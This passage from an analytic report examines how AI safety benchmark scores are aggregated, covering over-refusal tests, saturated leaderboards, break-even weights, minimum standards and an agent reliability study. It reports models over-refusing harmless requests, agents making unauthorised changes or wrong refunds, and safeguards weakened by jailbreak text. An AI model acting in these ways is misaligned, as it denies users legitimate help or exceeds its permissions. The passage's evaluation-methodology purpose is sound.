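The average rises by (20 + 20 − 25)/3 = 5 points. With only one benchmark of harmful requests, it would have fallen by 2.5 points, so whether the average rises or falls depends on how many near-duplicate benchmarks the suite contains. The model has also become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If we treat refusal as the decision in signal detection theory, d′, which measures this ability, falls from 1.53 to 1.23.

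Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured what such opposition does to an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test. The average correlation between the three is

(0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3 ≈ −0.18.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three scores rise with strictness, changes this to 0.78. The researchers also gave each held-out model 25 items chosen to suit its estimated level and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full average. The rank correlation was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. For the average of all eight benchmarks, with 25 items drawn at random, the same reversal raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82. That gain was larger than any they got from improving how they chose items.

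Reversing one score improves the average because that score otherwise partly cancels out the other two. If each score has a variance of 1, the variance of their sum is 3 + 2 × (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) = 1.9 before the reversal and 7.66 after it. The unreversed average therefore loses about three quarters of the variance that could distinguish the models, and noise is large compared with what remains.

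Averaging in reversed OR-Bench-Hard scores gives a good measure of strictness but a bad measure of safety in any sense a user would want, since it gives credit for refusing harmless requests. An index of desirable behaviour has to keep OR-Bench-Hard's original scoring direction. It will then need more items to reach the same precision, and it won't show much about how well a model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones separately.

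Sha and Zhao proved how little it can say. If two scores in standard units correlate at ρ, a weighted average of them does best at following both when the weights are equal, and its correlation with each is then

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

The last column below applies the formula for reversed pairs to this ceiling.

| Correlation between the two scores | Best correlation of an average with both | Pairs of models that the average orders differently from either score |
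|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 7% |
| 0.65 (strictness and contextual harm) | 0.91 | 14% |
| 0 (about the figure for strictness and truthfulness) | 0.71 | 25% |
| −0.67 (HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard) | 0.41 | 37% |

An averaged safety score loses little information when its component scores agree, but it summarizes them poorly when they conflict, which is when a buyer most needs guidance.

### Saturated benchmarks

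HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard that supplied the HarmBench data in the earlier analysis, computes its overall score as the mean of five benchmark scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, *HELM Safety*, 2024). Stewart and colleagues found that three of the leaderboard's sets of harmful requests are nearly saturated, with pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94.

A benchmark on which all models score about the same adds a similar amount to every average and hardly affects the order. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six models:

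| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench has 20% of the weight but accounts for about 82% of the variance in the overall scores of these six models. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be level with GPT-5. The differences between their overall scores therefore mostly reflect one benchmark, which mixes several behaviours. A quarter of HarmBench's items ask for copyrighted text, so those items alone can move the overall score by 0.05. According to Stanford HAI, most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, a range of 0.08.

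Standardizing the scores before averaging them, as statisticians often do, would give the five benchmarks equal influence, but it would make the average worse by magnifying small differences on SimpleSafetyTests. That benchmark has 100 prompts, and the six models score between 0.92 and 1.00 on it. After standardizing, one of its prompts would count for about as much as 8 percentage points on HarmBench.

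Saturated tests are useless for ranking the leading models, but they can still reveal safety problems. Kaiyom and colleagues thought it telling that good models still failed some prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, whose prompts are meant to be obviously unsafe. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, both wrote an email persuading strangers to send the user money. A sudden drop in a model's score on this test would be worth investigating.

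### The case for a single score

A hospital that buys one model, or a regulator that approves one and rejects another, still has to turn many measurements into a single decision. Anyone who prefers a factual model to a cautious one has weighted one quality against the other, whether or not they wrote the weights down. A published score at least lets others see the weights and dispute them.

An index also does not have to measure a single trait, provided that its weights reflect its makers' priorities. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) ranks countries on three pillars, weighted 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and reports the results under other weights. The choice of weights matters for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Stewart and colleagues, who criticize HELM Safety's average, accept that ranking overall safety is enough for some purposes. They object to treating a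 higher total as evidence that a model is better on a particular attribute.

Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects the ranking. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks for agents, averages nine metrics for 13 models. Its developers tried leaving out each metric in turn, changing the balance between metrics scored by a judge model and metrics computed by a program, and replacing the mean with the median. The same three models came top each time, and the full ranking barely changed (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was at least 0.974). With results this stable, arguing over weights would be pointless. These checks take little effort, so anyone who publishes an average should run them.

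### Break-even weights

When the weights do matter, an evaluator can report the weight at which two models tie. Suppose model A scores 0.9 on factuality and 0.4 on abstention, and model B scores 0.7 on both. If factuality has weight *w* and abstention has the rest, A wins when

0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) > 0.7,

which means *w* > 0.6. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. More generally, the break-even weight is B's lead on abstention divided by the sum of the two leads, here 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3).

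At the break-even weight of 60%, one point of factuality is worth 1.5 points of abstention. It is easier to ask a buyer about that trade-off than to ask how important factuality is. The break-even weight depends on the scales used. If testers rescored abstention so that the same gap came out as 0.15 instead of 0.3, it would fall to 43%. Noise in the scores also makes it uncertain. If each of the two leads has an independent standard error of 0.03, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 52% to 68%, and there is no clear winner for a buyer whose weight falls in that range.

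In *StoreBench* (2026), where agents run an online shop, the order of two models depends on how the score is weighted. The standard score gives business results a weight of 70%, reliability 20% and continuity 10%, and puts Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. When the developers moved 20 percentage points of weight from business results to reliability, Sol led by 0.619 to 0.608. The scores change linearly with the weights, so the two models tie when reliability has a weight of about 31%. The top four models kept their order under all the weightings the developers tried.

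### Minimum standards

Any weighted average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that such a score can always rank a system that is worse on a critical dimension above one that is better on it. The paper is about software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the argument is general. If safety has 80% of the weight, a gain of more than 40 points elsewhere outweighs a loss of 10 points on safety. Increasing the weight on safety raises the gain required but never stops gains elsewhere from offsetting a safety loss.

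A buyer who sets a minimum score of 0.5 on abstention rules out model A, however factual it is. Minimums also prevent a high score on one benchmark from offsetting a low score on an opposed one. With a minimum of 70% on every benchmark, the model that became stricter fails on harmful requests before the change and on harmless requests after it, although its average never falls below 70%.

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services from China's market regulator and standards administration, sets separate limits for refusal and over-refusal. It took effect in November 2025. In testing, a service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of 300 legitimate questions, so it fails if it refuses everything or answers everything.

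Noise affects minimum scores too. If passing requires at least 285 refusals out of 300 questions, a service whose true refusal rate is 93% still has about a one in ten chance of passing. Lonkar would therefore apply the limit to a cautious estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. Testers would need to see at least 292 refusals out of 300 to be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is at least 95%. Requiring models to meet several minimums can also reject good ones by chance. A model with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent standards has only a 60% chance of meeting all ten.

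The main weakness of minimums is that a model just above the minimum counts the same as one far above it. Someone also has to choose where to set each minimum, which is as much a value judgement as choosing a weight. Lonkar's solution is to use minimums to decide which systems are acceptable and a score only to rank the ones that pass.

Averages that penalize imbalance lie between the two methods. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends recalculating a ranking with a series of such averages, from the ordinary mean to the minimum score. With a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, model A needs a factuality weight of 69% to beat model B, up from 60%. With the minimum score, A loses to B at any weight.

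### Profiles

A profile gives a separate score for each trait and lets readers decide how to combine them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) recommends this after finding that models that were strong overall were not the strongest in every area. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom when the benchmark pooled its measures of positive behaviour, but it had the best positive scores on support for creativity, so the pooled ranking would have misled a writer looking for a collaborator.

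Profiles avoid all three faults of averages only if each score measures a distinct trait. Listing HarmBench and SORRY-Bench separately could lead readers to count the same strength twice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks measure separate abilities, and checking whether a new benchmark adds anything to the ones already in use.

Splitting a test into narrower scores makes each score less precise because it rests on fewer items. The resulting profile can be mostly noise, as the confidence profiles across six fields of knowledge nearly were. A profile also doesn't determine which of two models to buy. But it lets a hospital and a software company apply different weights and minimums to the same published figures.

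### An average that leaves safety out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses all of these methods. In this study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models with two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

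- consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it copes with rewording, faults and changes in its tools;
- predictability: whether its confidence reflects its success;
- safety: how rarely it breaks rules, such as those against unauthorised changes or wrong refunds, and how little harm results.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers exclude safety because they consider violations "inherently a *tail phenomenon*", meaning rare events with large consequences. They treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

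The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes a catastrophe, with the maximum severity of 1, in 1% of runs and commits no other violations would score 0.99. If safety were a fourth component of the average, the catastrophes would lower the overall score by 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would offset that loss.

Reporting safety separately doesn't entirely solve the problem, because the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of runs also scores 0.99. Readers need the number of severe violations as well, which the study charts for customer service. That count can still miss rare violations, because the customer-service benchmark has only 26 usable tasks, or 130 runs per model. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of runs has about a 27% chance of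 completing 130 independent runs without causing one.

The separation also had a more practical reason. In *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they were still working out how to measure safety.

Averaging the three dimensions may cancel out some of the differences between models, because calibration and robustness generally improved with model size while consistency often got worse. This could partly explain why overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases. The predictability component is 1 minus the Brier score, which favours accurate agents even when calibration is perfect. It therefore depends on raw capability, although the researchers describe their dimensions as independent of it.

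They call their choices subjective, advise users to look at the individual metrics, and suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it leaves a trial. These levels should rise with the agent's autonomy, because an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

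### Which comparisons the scores justify

The claim that model A is better than model B at refusing harmful requests is about a specific trait. Supporting it requires tests of that trait, preferably with different scorers, and a lead larger than the noise. The claim is easiest to defend when the models are far apart. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell varied the prompts and scorers, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved around. A single benchmark's ranking is therefore least reliable for buyers choosing between models in the middle.

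"Better on every trait measured" is a stronger claim because it holds for any positive weights, but it is true less often. Among the six models on HELM Safety, the overall score orders all 15 pairs, but one model does at least as well as the other on all five benchmarks in only five pairs. Some of the other ten pairs still have a clear winner in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trails Grok 4 by 0.01 on XSTest and leads on the other four benchmarks. If those four share the remaining weight equally, XSTest would need about 94% of the total weight to put Grok 4 ahead.

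For other pairs, the only defensible claim is that one model is better under these weights. GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the plain average, but Claude would win if BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, had more than half of the weight and the other four tests shared the rest. A developer who cites such a lead should publish the weights, the point at which changing them would reverse the order, and the range of ranks that noise allows.

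None of these comparisons justifies calling a model safe. Kaiyom and colleagues say that HELM Safety can't show a model is safe because it doesn't cover all risks. The ranking of models can also change with the test conditions. GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o mini on ordinary HarmBench prompts (0.898 versus 0.849), but lower when the researchers added text designed to break through the models' safeguards (0.602 versus 0.765).
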